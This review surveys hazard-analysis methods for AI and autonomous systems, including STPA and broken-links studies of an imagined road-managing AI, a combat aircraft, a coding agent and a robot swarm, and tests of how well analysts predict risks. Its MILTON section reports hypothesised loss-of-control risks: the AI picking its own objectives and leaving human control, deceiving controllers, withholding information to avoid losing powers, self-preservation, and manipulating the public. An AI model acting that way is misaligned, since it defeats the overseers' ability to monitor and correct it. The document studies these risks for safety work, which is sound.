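STPA thus gives the analyst a more specific prompt for finding a wrongly set goal than Net-HARMS does, but the analyst still needs the knowledge to respond to it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case like B, in which an American health-care model selected patients for extra care. The model used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers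 were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it. An STPA prompt would have directed them to that measure, but they might have replied that cost was a reasonable guide to illness.

### STPA studies of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA's four steps to a published scenario in which an AI company's own agent might leak confidential code, and found possible causes ranging from a software bug to commercial pressure on the staff who could shut the agent down. Mylius argues that an unstructured analysis may miss such causes, but accepts that other systematic methods might find them too.

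The most common criticism of STPA is that it takes too much effort. In response, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but that estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported the pilot co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a similar trial, with one or two people working on one threat, and compare the results with those of their current methods.

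Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent working in a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The controllers in their map are a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types.

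Two of these types closely match the refund cases. "Stale or Cached Feedback" describes case A. "Feedback Measures the Wrong Dimension" covers cases like B, where the feedback is accurate but measures a property that is only related to the important one. The analysis began with a map and produced a taxonomy, which the shop could use as a set of prompts. The taxonomy also includes human mechanisms, such as "Automation Bias / Over-Trust", in which a controller stops checking because things have gone well in the past. Carlucci and colleagues link this type to unsafe actions by the AI agent as well as by people, but give no evidence that an agent becomes complacent.

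Carlucci and colleagues also used FRAM, a method for finding harm that arises from ordinary variation even when every control works as designed. For example, a company may upgrade its model overnight while its safeguards remain adjusted to the old one. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, an assumption they had to drop for an AI agent. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it would not suit an agent working against its controls.

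Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different map and found different hazards. They had no data on how often anything happens, so they did not rank their findings. They also have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice.

The study closest to the refund example, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical calendar agent. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved, and each tool does what it should. Doshi and colleagues started with what each person values, which for the user is privacy. From that they derived a loss (a leak of private information), the behaviour that would cause it, and a requirement that emails leave such details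 out.

They then turned the requirement into a rule that software outside the agent can enforce. Each piece of data carries a label such as "private", and the software blocks any email that would send private data to someone not entitled to it. They checked this in a formal model, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This proof is about a simplified model, and it holds in practice only if the labels are right.

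For the shop, the same procedure would lead to the limit check in the payment system that SHERPA already suggested for case B. STPA also gives a reason to go back to the developer, because the developer's training measure may be causing errors in claims that no simple rule covers, such as a claim that a coat is faulty.

Other researchers have had to adapt the method. *RL-STPA* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, presents STPA's steps as clearly suited to engineered components but in need of reinterpretation for a trained neural network. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), the researchers wanted members of the public and officials to help analyse government algorithms. They found the full procedure too complex for that, so participants only helped to draw the map, which the researchers used in their own analysis.

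Language models can do some of the work, as they did for Carlucci and colleagues, but the analysis can then go wrong in new ways. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to perform hazard analysis. The tool's hazards include a tampered system description that influences the results and a report issued with unresolved errors.

### Breaking functions and resources instead of messages

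Work domain analysis uses another kind of map, which shows a work system's purposes and resources but not the order of the steps. In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan treat it as the first phase of cognitive work analysis, a broader approach to studying jobs, and use a home as their example. The map has five levels: the system's purposes, the values by which people judge it, its general functions, the processes that its equipment supports, and the equipment itself. Links between the levels show how each thing is achieved and why it is there.

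In the refund example, the database is a piece of equipment. It stores the refund limit (a process), which the shop needs to judge claims (a function). Judging claims keeps payments within policy (a value), which helps the shop run a fair and affordable refund service (a purpose).

The broken-nodes variant removes one item at a time, such as a function or a resource, and the analyst follows the links upwards to see what is affected. Without the database, for instance, the shop cannot judge claims properly, which puts its money and its customers at risk. The analyst doesn't need to know which steps the agent will take, which helps with agents that make their own plans. But case A is easy to miss, because the database is present and working, and only its contents are out of date. To catch it, the analyst would have to ask about damaged or outdated items as well as missing ones.

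An analyst could reach case B by applying the same question to the values. If "payments within policy" disappears from the map, customer satisfaction is the main value left for judging decisions, and an agent that serves it will pay for the 45-day-old coat. The developer's training did nearly this. The shop would discover it only by comparing the values on its map with the measure the developer used.

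## Risk assessments carried out on autonomous and AI systems

Anyone who analyses the refund shop already knows which two failures to look for. Researchers have also applied hazard methods to larger systems whose failures nobody knew in advance, including a road network, a combat aircraft, mines and a swarm of robots. Most of these systems were imaginary or not yet in service, so the researchers had no accident records to check their results against, and they often judged the results themselves. Such studies can show that people are able to use a method on an AI system and what kinds of risks they identify with it, but not whether those risks are real, whether others are missing, or which ones matter most.

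### An imagined AI that runs a state's roads

McLean and colleagues based their road traffic study on an imagined AI called MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network). They assumed it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do a wide range of mental tasks about as well as people or better. An Australian state government would own it and use it from around 2050 to manage the state's roads. MILTON would control driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, and would reach the public through apps, radio and social media. Its goals would be safety, efficiency, a cleaner environment and lower costs.

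The eight authors supplied all the expertise. In three online workshops, they worked out what such a system might consist of, starting from a model of how Australia controls its roads today. Six of them then met for two days to draw the three networks that the broken-links method needs, using their own experience and published work on road technology and general AI. The other two, including Stanton, reviewed the networks. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that no experts on such a system exist because nobody is building one.

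The result is much bigger than the Hawk map, with 5 broad tasks and 15 links, 33 agents and 546 links, and 41 items of information and 433 links. McLean and colleagues write that the network of agents includes only MILTON's links, but in a network of 33 agents MILTON could have at most 64. They probably drew the wider network and then broke only MILTON's links. Judging by its published scores, MILTON sends information to 19 agents and receives it from 12, so about 31 of the 546 links would have gone into the risk analysis.

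Breaking the links produced 363 risks, 141 between tasks and 222 between agents. One author then sorted the risks by what they threatened, and a second checked the sorting. A risk could go into more than one category.

| Category | Risks between tasks | Risks between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
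| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | None reported | 26 | 26 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

McLean and colleagues found nearly nine times as many risks to safety as to the environment, but these counts depend on how finely they divided the information. Their list includes many items that bear on safety, such as crash data, hazards, incidents, road conditions and the behaviour of road users, but only one called "environmental data" and one called "financial data". All six environmental risks that they give as examples come from the loss of environmental data, and all six economic ones from the loss of financial data. Dividing environmental data into noise, exhaust fumes and damage to wildlife would have produced more environmental risks for the same roads. The counts therefore do not show that an AI road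 manager would be nine times as dangerous to road users as to the environment.

They also present it as a core finding that missing information would stop MILTON, or the road system, from learning and improving. By their count, this applies to 362 of the 363 risks, so it cannot help anyone choose which risks to fix. The finding also follows from the method's question, since anyone who fails to receive information has less to learn from.

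The risks to public relations are more informative. If MILTON does not tell the public how well it is meeting its goals, people may stop trusting it and press the government to remove it. McLean and colleagues report that earlier research on general AI had not identified this risk. As in the Hawk study, much of the benefit came from drawing the map. They found the risk because they had asked what work a road manager would have to do, and one of the five tasks was dealing with the public.

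Unlike the Hawk tables, the printed examples have no column for remedies, and the risks are not rated for likelihood or severity. A transport department would therefore have a list of 363 risks with no indication of which to address first.

### Where the loss-of-control risks came from

The 21 risks of MILTON removing itself from human control attract the most attention because they resemble the main worry of many AI safety researchers. McLean and colleagues already had this risk in mind. In their introduction, they list it among the dangers that earlier writers had proposed, citing a 2021 review by McLean and others. It is therefore unclear whether breaking links would have led them to it without that prior knowledge. They print six examples, which the table paraphrases.

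| From | To | Information that does not arrive | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the AI (task) | Operating the AI (task) | MILTON's objectives | MILTON may choose its own objectives and leave human control to pursue them |
| MILTON | Its controllers | Reasons for its decisions | Controllers distrust MILTON, and it may become dishonest with them |
| MILTON | Its controllers | Its behaviour | Controllers cannot check it against rules and ethics, or control it |
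| MILTON | Its controllers | Its plans | Controllers do not know what it intends and lose some control |
| MILTON | Its controllers | Scenarios it has imagined | Controllers distrust it and cannot stop harmful plans |
| MILTON | Its controllers | What it is aware of | Controllers do not know how it reasons and may lose control |

The last four rows follow fairly directly from the broken link. People who cannot see what a machine is doing or planning will struggle to control it, and an analyst could conclude this without having read anything about general AI. The rows describe a failure of supervision, much like the refund shop's supervisor not receiving the record of decisions, and they apply whether or not MILTON wants to escape.

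In the first row, the prediction that MILTON itself does the removing does not follow from the missing message. A conventional traffic computer that received no objectives would stop or carry on with its old settings. To predict that MILTON would choose new ones, the analyst has to assume that it is a system that does this, an assumption that comes from the literature on general AI. The same applies to the dishonesty in the second row, since the table gives no reason why a lost explanation would make MILTON deceive people.

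The analysts' reading also shaped the map. The 41 items of information include MILTON's plans, awareness and imagination, threats to the AI and threats from it. An analyst cannot break a link for an item that is not on the list, and someone modelling ordinary traffic software would be unlikely to have listed "imagination". In the modelled design, people monitor only one of the five tasks, the management of the AI itself, which makes a loss of control easier to predict. The printed examples include none of the three self-preservation risks, so a reader cannot trace those risks back to a link.

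The method made the general worry that an AI might escape control more useful to a designer by producing a table of five kinds of information that the controllers need from MILTON. McLean and colleagues conclude that such a system must be able to show people what it knows and intends. They also point out that MILTON might withhold this information deliberately, for example to hide a rise in crashes and avoid losing some of its powers. The broken-links method treats a faulty cable and a deliberate omission as the same broken link, although they need different remedies.

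Some of their most alarming ideas involve no broken link. They suggest that MILTON could use social media to turn people against human drivers, or recommend abolishing roads on the grounds that they kill too many people. In both scenarios MILTON has all the information it needs and pursues its goal too far, as the refund agent does in case B. These ideas come from the discussion of the results, which goes beyond the 363 risks.

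### An imagined combat aircraft

The same eight researchers also studied an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by a general AI. They began with the broken-nodes method, which removes purposes, values, functions or equipment, rather than messages, from a map. In *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) concluded that the most critical risks arose when the AI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly.

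Salmon, McLean and colleagues later used broken links as well, in *When tomorrow comes* (2024), which sorts the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose skills and independence by leaving too much to machines. The armed forces could manage most of the performance risks through the processes they already use to design equipment. But Salmon and colleagues report that conventional safety management has never had to deal with the goal alignment and superintelligence risks. They propose controls on the developers, inside the AI and in the wider work system.

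The order of the two studies suggests that broken nodes were enough to reveal the goal risks, because the team had described those risks before it broke any links. This fits the refund example, where removing a value from the map could lead the analyst to case B.

The superintelligence risks are different. An analyst cannot determine how intelligent an aircraft's AI will become from a map of the aircraft's purposes and equipment, so the researchers had to assume it. They reached similar conclusions about the aircraft and MILTON, but this is weak confirmation because the same people made the same assumptions about both.

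Both studies concern a future that may be closer than the researchers expected. McLean and colleagues chose 2050 because the forecasts they cite put the arrival of general AI between 2040 and 2070. Those forecasts date from 2011 and 2016, before much of today's progress. McLean and colleagues give GPT-4 as their example of an advanced model. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade.

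An earlier arrival would leave less time to develop controls, but researchers can now rely less on imagination because AI agents already make plans, write down their reasoning and act through tools. A team could put an agent in charge of simulated traffic, withhold its objectives and see whether it stops, asks for instructions or makes up its own objectives. This would test the first row of the table above, at least for current agents.

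### AI agents under human control

Other researchers have used STPA to analyse systems closer to those in use. They have to decide whether the AI agent counts as a controller or only as something that people control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines a hypothetical intelligence system in which an AI agent reads conversations and flags any that suggest a planned bomb attack. The human operators are the only controllers, and the paper lists four unsafe actions by them. They might leave an inadequate agent running, stop or correct it too late, introduce errors elsewhere by updating it unnecessarily, or take it out of service and then put it back after wrongly deciding that it is safe.

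For the refund shop, an analysis like this would highlight the supervisor who lets a faulty agent keep paying. It would apply equally to cases A and B, but the shop could not use it to find out what was wrong with the agent, because the payment itself would not be on the list.

Carlucci and colleagues treat the coding agent in their study as a controller too. Their table of unsafe commands covers both the agent's actions, such as writing code and running commands on a computer, and those of the software engineer who supervises it. The engineer can shut down a copy of the model. The table lists it as unsafe to leave the model running when it has stopped responding to messages, or to wait until it has refused several commands before shutting it down. It also lists shutting down a model that is working normally. A company that worried only about losing control might overlook this hazard, because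 the shutdown command is itself a safeguard.

### Four methods in three mining workshops

*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues at the University of Queensland, describes three one-day workshops held in 2021, where people from the mining industry tried four hazard methods on the same cases. The workshops covered driverless haulage at a surface mine, automated coal cutting underground and a remote-controlled coal plant, with eight or nine industry participants at each. The cases were generalised versions of such operations, and the researchers warn mining companies not to use the results as assessments of their own sites.

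Two of the four methods are traditional. In HAZID (hazard identification), a group lists unwanted events with their causes, consequences and controls. In FMECA (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis), the group lists the ways each component can fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The other two methods are STPA and SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience).

SAfER includes a list of seven human behaviours. The analyst identifies the signs an operator needs to watch, then asks what would happen if the operator did nothing, reacted automatically, guessed, copied others, followed a cue, followed the procedure or reasoned the problem out. The list describes the people around the machine, so it can be used even if human categories do not fit the machine itself. The refund shop could apply it to the supervisor, who might approve the agent's decisions out of habit.

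After trying the methods, participants rated them from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most effective or the easiest to learn.

| Method | Average effectiveness | Average ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These averages are not enough to rank the methods. Hassall and colleagues have no follow-up surveys from the haulage workshop, and between two and five people answered each question in the other two workshops. If one of eight respondents scored a method two points higher throughout, its average would rise by 0.25, almost the whole gap in effectiveness between first and last place. Participation was voluntary, and pandemic restrictions cut the time available. No workshop managed to complete SAfER, which received the highest score for effectiveness.

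Hassall and colleagues observed that all four methods identified similar information. The choice of method might matter little, or the similarity might come from the design of the workshops. The agenda gave each method 75 minutes, always in the same order, with HAZID first and STPA last. By the time a group started on STPA, it had discussed the same machines for nearly four hours and could carry over what it had found. To compare the methods independently, the researchers would have needed a different group for each one, or at least a different order in each workshop.

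The comments are more useful than the scores. Participants found HAZID easy because they knew it, but said it depends on people who remember what has gone wrong before, which makes it hard to use on a new system. They found FMECA hard to apply to interactions between people and machines. STPA's diagram of who controls what took time to draw, but many participants liked it, and it made the rest of the analysis fairly straightforward.

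Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and suggest testing a combination further. Analysts would draw the interaction diagram first, then list failures, and then use a version of SAfER for the operators' decisions. Practical experience led them to pair a system map with lists of failures, as Net-HARMS and STPA do. However, they did not test the combination, and their review of 20 earlier publications gave mixed results on whether newer methods are better than traditional ones.

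### A robot swarm in a cloakroom

Engineers in Bristol have built 20 small robots that work as a swarm. Each robot reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions without a central plan. The engineers want the swarm to store and return coats at events with up to 1,000 guests, though it has not yet been used in a real cloakroom. An earlier risk analysis found that the robots might gather in front of a fire exit. This risk is emergent because it can arise without any robot malfunctioning.

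*Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) looks for risks in the organisation around the swarm. Carl Macrae drew up SOTEC, a list of failure patterns, after studying a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. It groups the patterns by source: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with gaps in knowledge) and cultural. Winter wrote a scenario for each pattern, asked a computer scientist and two swarm engineers whether it was plausible, and revised it in response.

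In one scenario, a robot's upward-facing camera fails, so it behaves as if it were carrying a container when it is not. Other robots give way to it and the floor becomes cluttered. In another, a lone operator who has been on duty for nine hours misses a warning. In a third, which resembles case B, the company judges the swarm by how many containers it collects. The swarm starts to put each belonging in a separate container instead of several together, which raises the count without improving the service. The pattern behind this scenario, "performative production", covers organisations that concentrate on a narrow measure of success. It is a much more direct prompt for a wrongly chosen goal than SHERPA's "wrong selection made".

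Winter and colleagues count 24 scenarios and 24 matching requirements for regulators. These counts do not measure how risky the swarm is, because they wrote one scenario for each pattern on the list. They also report that the team recognised 22 of the 24 patterns as they stood and renamed the other two to suit a system at an early stage of development, so the list made sense to the people who build the robots. But all three of those experts were co-authors, and their finding the scenarios plausible is weaker evidence than observing the scenarios would be.

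The team asked whether each scenario was plausible but did not estimate its probability, because it thought that trying to measure risk accurately did not suit complex organisations and unpredictable surroundings. This avoids false precision but leaves a regulator with no order of priority among the 24 scenarios. The experts' own experience may also have limited the scenarios. Winter and colleagues note that none of the engineers had an evident disability, though disabled guests might find it harder to reach a robot that stops two metres away.

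### A score for each risk at a robot workbench

In *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) divide the job into steps, as in SHERPA, and apply guide words such as "early", "late" and "other than" to the critical steps. They then rank the risks by multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 10. They considered basing their method on STPA but thought it required too much modelling, time and expertise.

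The six authors tried this on a computer simulation of a workbench where a robot presses bearings into skateboard wheels and a person fits the wheels to the board. They agreed the scores among themselves, and at least five had to accept each one. They scored the job first with few or no safeguards, then with the safeguards they proposed.

| Scenario | Recorded source of the cause | Score before (severity × likelihood) | Score after |
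|---|---|---|---|
| Press starts unexpectedly | Communication | 5 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Robot places wheel badly | Environment | 4 × 8 = 32 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Next cycle starts too early | Communication | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Operator reaches in too early and gets pinched | Presumed human error | 5 × 9 = 45 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Operator reaches in too early and suffers a puncture wound | Presumed human error | 7 × 9 = 63 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

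The drop in the scores is a prediction, since nobody has installed the safeguards or counted any injuries. Oddly, the severity score for a badly placed wheel rises from 4 to 6 with the safeguards, and the paper does not explain why. The rise is easy to miss because severity is multiplied by likelihood, and the estimated likelihood falls so far that the total still improves.

Their method corrects for rare but serious events. A risk with a severity of 7 and a likelihood of 1 would score only 7, which counts as low. Hamrikova and colleagues therefore treat any risk with a severity of 7 or more as at least "increased", however unlikely, and require further safeguards. The refund shop could use a rule like this for errors its new agent has never made, which SHERPA would automatically rate as unlikely.

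The assessment lists "presumed human error" beside its two highest scores, although it also records that nothing at the workbench would stop an operator from reaching in too early. It could equally have named the layout as the cause, as Chapanis did with the levers in the B-17. The label did no harm in this case, because the remedies, cameras that detect the operator's arms and limits on the robot's force, don't depend on the operator being more careful. The workbench is now being built so that the force of real contacts can be measured. Those measurements will improve the severity scores, but replacing the likelihood scores would require recording how often operators reach in too early.

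## Do analysts using these methods find the right risks?

The researchers who assessed MILTON, the combat aircraft and the robot swarm mostly judged their own results. Others have tested the methods more strictly by training a group of people in a method, giving them all the same task and scoring their predictions. The scores can measure reliability, which is how closely the results agree when analysts repeat an analysis or several analysts do it separately. They can also measure validity, which is how closely the predictions match a standard, such as an expert's list of risks or a record of errors people made.

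A reliable analyst can still be wrong. For example, one who always removes row 4 from the refund shop's SHERPA table will miss case B every time.

### Hits, misses and the number of possible risks

The tester sorts every possible risk into one of four groups:

- a hit, which the analyst predicted and the standard includes;
- a miss, which the standard includes but the analyst did not predict;
- a false alarm, which the analyst predicted but the standard does not include;
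- a correct rejection, which appears in neither.

Suppose experts list 40 risks for the refund agent. An analyst predicts 30, and 18 of them are on the experts' list. That makes 18 hits, 22 misses and 12 false alarms. The number of correct rejections depends on how many risks the analyst could have named. If the tester counts 100 possible risks, there are 48 correct rejections, and if the tester counts 1,000, there are 948.

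Recent tests combine the four numbers in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections, the formula is:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √((H + FA) × (H + M) × (CR + FA) × (CR + M))

The coefficient is 1 if the predictions match the standard perfectly, 0 if they are no better than guessing, and −1 if they are wrong in every case. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) treats 0.2 as a weak correlation, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

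Older tests of SHERPA instead use a sensitivity index, which is the average of two shares: the share of real risks that the analyst predicted, and the share of the other possible risks that the analyst left out. The index runs from 0 to 1, but guessing scores 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.7 is less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Predicting every possible risk, or none, also scores 0.5.

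| | 100 possible risks | 1,000 possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 18 | 18 |
| Misses | 22 | 22 |
| False alarms | 12 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 48 | 948 |
| Sensitivity index | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The analyst did exactly the same work in both columns. The score rises because 12 false alarms are a lot beside 48 correct rejections and very few beside 948. (It levels off at about 0.52, however many possible risks the tester adds.)

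Once the task analysis is complete, SHERPA's error modes determine the number of possible errors. The six refund operations have 27: ten for the action, six for the check, three each for the two retrievals and the message to the customer, and two for the selection. In a broken-links or STPA analysis, analysts describe the risks in their own words, so the tester has to decide how many risks they could have named. A difference in score between two methods may come partly from that decision.

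Testers also have to decide what counts as a match. If the experts wrote "agent uses an old limit" and the analyst wrote "shop pays for a 45-day-old coat", a lenient tester would record a hit, while a strict one would record a miss and a false alarm.

### Tests of SHERPA

The early tests involved public machines, where testers could watch people make errors. In 1996 Baber and Stanton compared predicted errors with those people made at a London Underground ticket machine. They found that the predictions compared favourably with the observations and took far less time to produce. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* reports that SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, and that observers saw nine of them across more than 300 purchases. But the study had only two analysts, both experts in their methods.

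In later experiments, students who were beginners predicted the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. The testers then watched 75 purchases and saw nine types of error. According to Stanton and Baber, 36 students trained in SHERPA predicted more of these errors than 36 who had been taught only about human error in general. The SHERPA students also tended to predict many errors that never occurred. The method offers up to ten error modes for each action, and beginners would rather include too many than too few.

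Stanton and Stevenage published the first results from this task in 1998. Students using SHERPA had an average sensitivity index of 0.76 on their first attempt, 0.74 on their second and 0.73 on their third, so practice did not improve their scores. Stanton and Baber report correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between attempts. They call this moderate and suggest it may reflect the students' inexperience.

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues tested analysts on a harder task. Eight engineering graduates predicted the errors pilots would make during an automatic landing at New Orleans, then did so again four weeks later. They had a task analysis, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. To check the predictions, the researchers surveyed 46 airline pilots who flew the same aircraft. The pilots reported 57 types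 of error, and 78% of the pilots had at some time turned the heading knob when they meant to change the speed.

The graduates' average sensitivity index was 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second, and the two attempts had a correlation of about 0.7. Applying the Matthews formula to the counts from the second attempt gives lower individual scores, between 0.27 and 0.51, with an average of 0.41.

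Analysts with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to a safety team. On the second attempt, one graduate predicted 98 of the 104 errors counted as real, with 116 false alarms. Another predicted 71, with 42 false alarms. Both had a sensitivity index of 0.76, though the second had a slightly higher Matthews coefficient (0.51 against 0.46). Harris and colleagues argue that more false alarms are acceptable in a safety-critical industry if they come with more hits, which would favour the first graduate. Stanton and Baber worry that analysts who raise too many false alarms will lose credibility.

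Together, the eight analysts in the flight-deck study predicted 52 of the 57 reported errors with only four false alarms, which Harris and colleagues call exceptionally high validity. But pooling all their predictions should have produced at least 27 false alarms, because each graduate raised at least that many individually. The individual results are also based on 104 real errors instead of 57. Errors were evidently counted differently in the two sets of results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

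Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting pilot error*, compared four methods using the same landing and survey. They divided 37 undergraduates into groups using SHERPA, a hazard and operability study adapted for human error, a method based on question prompts, and the Human Error Template, the list for flight decks that includes "task repeated". The Template did best, with a sensitivity index of 0.66 on the first attempt and 0.65 on the second. Its users predicted 88% of the errors that pilots had reported, but an index of 0.66 with that hit rate means they also predicted about 56% of the possible errors that no pilot had reported.

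The researchers had developed the Template themselves, partly from a review of aviation incidents, and they think this is probably why it did well. The other lists came from the nuclear and process industries. By the same reasoning, a list drawn from records of AI agents, like the one by Wang and colleagues, might predict an agent's errors better than SHERPA's list does, but that would need its own test.

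### Whether investigators agree on a cause

Investigators use HFACS to classify causes they have already found, so it needs a different kind of test, mainly of whether two investigators would put the same cause in the same category. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports such a test for three other methods, whose users do much the same thing.

The researchers gave 30 people who worked in safety or human factors a list of the causes of the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and asked them to sort the list twice, four weeks apart. Analysts using AcciMap, a method that arranges causes by level from the road up to government, sorted 37 causes into eight levels. They put 76% of the causes at the same level both times. Among ten of the more experienced analysts, a typical pair agreed on the level of 57% of the causes. When the analysts drew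 links between causes, they repeated only 36% of their own links and agreed with a colleague on 27%.

The table gives the Matthews coefficients for the whole exercise. STAMP-CAST is the accident-analysis counterpart of STPA, and AcciNet assigns causes to a network of tasks.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
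| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with one another significantly more when using STAMP-CAST than when using either of the other two methods. This may be partly because the STAMP-CAST analysts had an easier exercise, with only 17 causes to sort and no links to draw. The low false alarm rates for all three methods are partly an artefact of the scoring, because an analyst who puts a cause at the same level twice gets one hit and seven correct rejections, one for each level not chosen.

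These figures do not apply directly to HFACS. It has four levels instead of eight, so investigators should find it easier to agree on the level, but they then have to choose a category within it. For the refund agent, two investigators could agree that the fault in case B was organisational and still disagree about whether it belonged under incentives or procedures.

### Tests of STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS

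Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of the system methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. They tested whether analysts using STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS repeated their own results and whether those results matched a standard. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them.

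Each extra risk that STPA predicts could be a hit or a false alarm, so its longer list does not make it the best of the three methods. The methods may not be equally good even though the test found no significant difference, because a test with few analysts can easily miss a real one. The result does count against choosing EAST-BL on the assumption that its set, link-by-link procedure will make analysts consistent.

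Hulme, McLean and others had already compared the same three methods in 2021, on elite women's road cycling. *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) tested only Net-HARMS and reported weak to moderate scores. All five of its authors also wrote the 2022 comparison, and the two papers may share data, so they may not be independent confirmations.

Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested Net-HARMS, which they had developed themselves. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* compared the predictions of two groups with an expert analysis. Dallat describes the participants as human factors researchers and people who run outdoor activities. Individuals in both groups did poorly, so neither a research background nor experience of the activity was enough. Validity improved significantly when Dallat and colleagues pooled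 each group's predictions.

### Why a group does better, and what it costs

Pooling helps because analysts overlook different things. Suppose five analysts examine the refund agent, which has 100 possible risks, and each does as well as the analyst in the earlier example. Each has a 45% chance of naming any given one of the experts' 40 risks and a 20% chance of naming any given one of the other 60. If their choices are unrelated, the shop can expect roughly the following results.

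| Risks the shop keeps | Hits (out of 40) | False alarms | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that one analyst names | 18 | 12 | 0.27 |
| Those that any of the five name | 38 | 40 | 0.34 |
| Those that at least three of the five name | 16 | 3 | 0.44 |

If the shop keeps every risk that any analyst reported, it catches nearly all the real ones, but more than half the list is false alarms. Keeping only the risks that at least three analysts reported would give the highest Matthews coefficient, but it would discard 22 real risks that only one or two analysts found. The coefficient gives no extra weight to missed risks, but a shop that can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes would probably prefer the longer list.

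*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds noise as well as true findings. The flight-deck studies mostly treat the noise as acceptable in exchange for the extra findings. Which view is right depends on how much work it takes to check each prediction. Checking may take little work for an AI agent, because the shop can set up many of the predicted situations and run the agent through them.

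Real analysts tend to notice the same obvious risks and overlook the same obscure ones. Their findings are therefore not independent, and a real group would gain less than the table shows. The gain would probably be smaller still if all five analysts were copies of one language model.

### An expert list is not the truth

Dallat and colleagues also asked subject experts to look at the participants' false alarms, and found that these may be credible risks. The experts' view matters because the standard used to identify false alarms was also only an opinion. The study's first two authors wrote it, and subject experts reviewed it.

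A small correction to the standard can change a score a great deal. If experts accepted 6 of the refund analyst's 12 false alarms as real risks, the analyst would have 24 hits and 6 false alarms. With 100 possible risks, the Matthews coefficient would rise from 0.27 to 0.45 without any change in the analyst's work. However, almost any risk can look credible once someone has written it down, so experts who review false alarms may accept too many of them.

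Observed errors are a firmer standard, but they tend to miss rare failures. In the ticket machine study, 90% of the error types appeared within the first 20 purchases and no new ones appeared after 75, so later testers settled on 75. A failure that happens once in a thousand purchases has a 93% chance of not appearing in 75, and an analyst who predicted it would then be marked as having raised a false alarm. Case A cannot happen until the shop changes its limit, so an analyst who predicted it would also be marked down if the tester watched the agent during a month when the limit did not change.

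The pilots' survey was broader because it asked about any error that pilots had ever made or knew a colleague had made, but it relied on their memory. Harris and colleagues also drew many of the survey's questions from the task analysis they gave the graduates, which may have made matches more likely.

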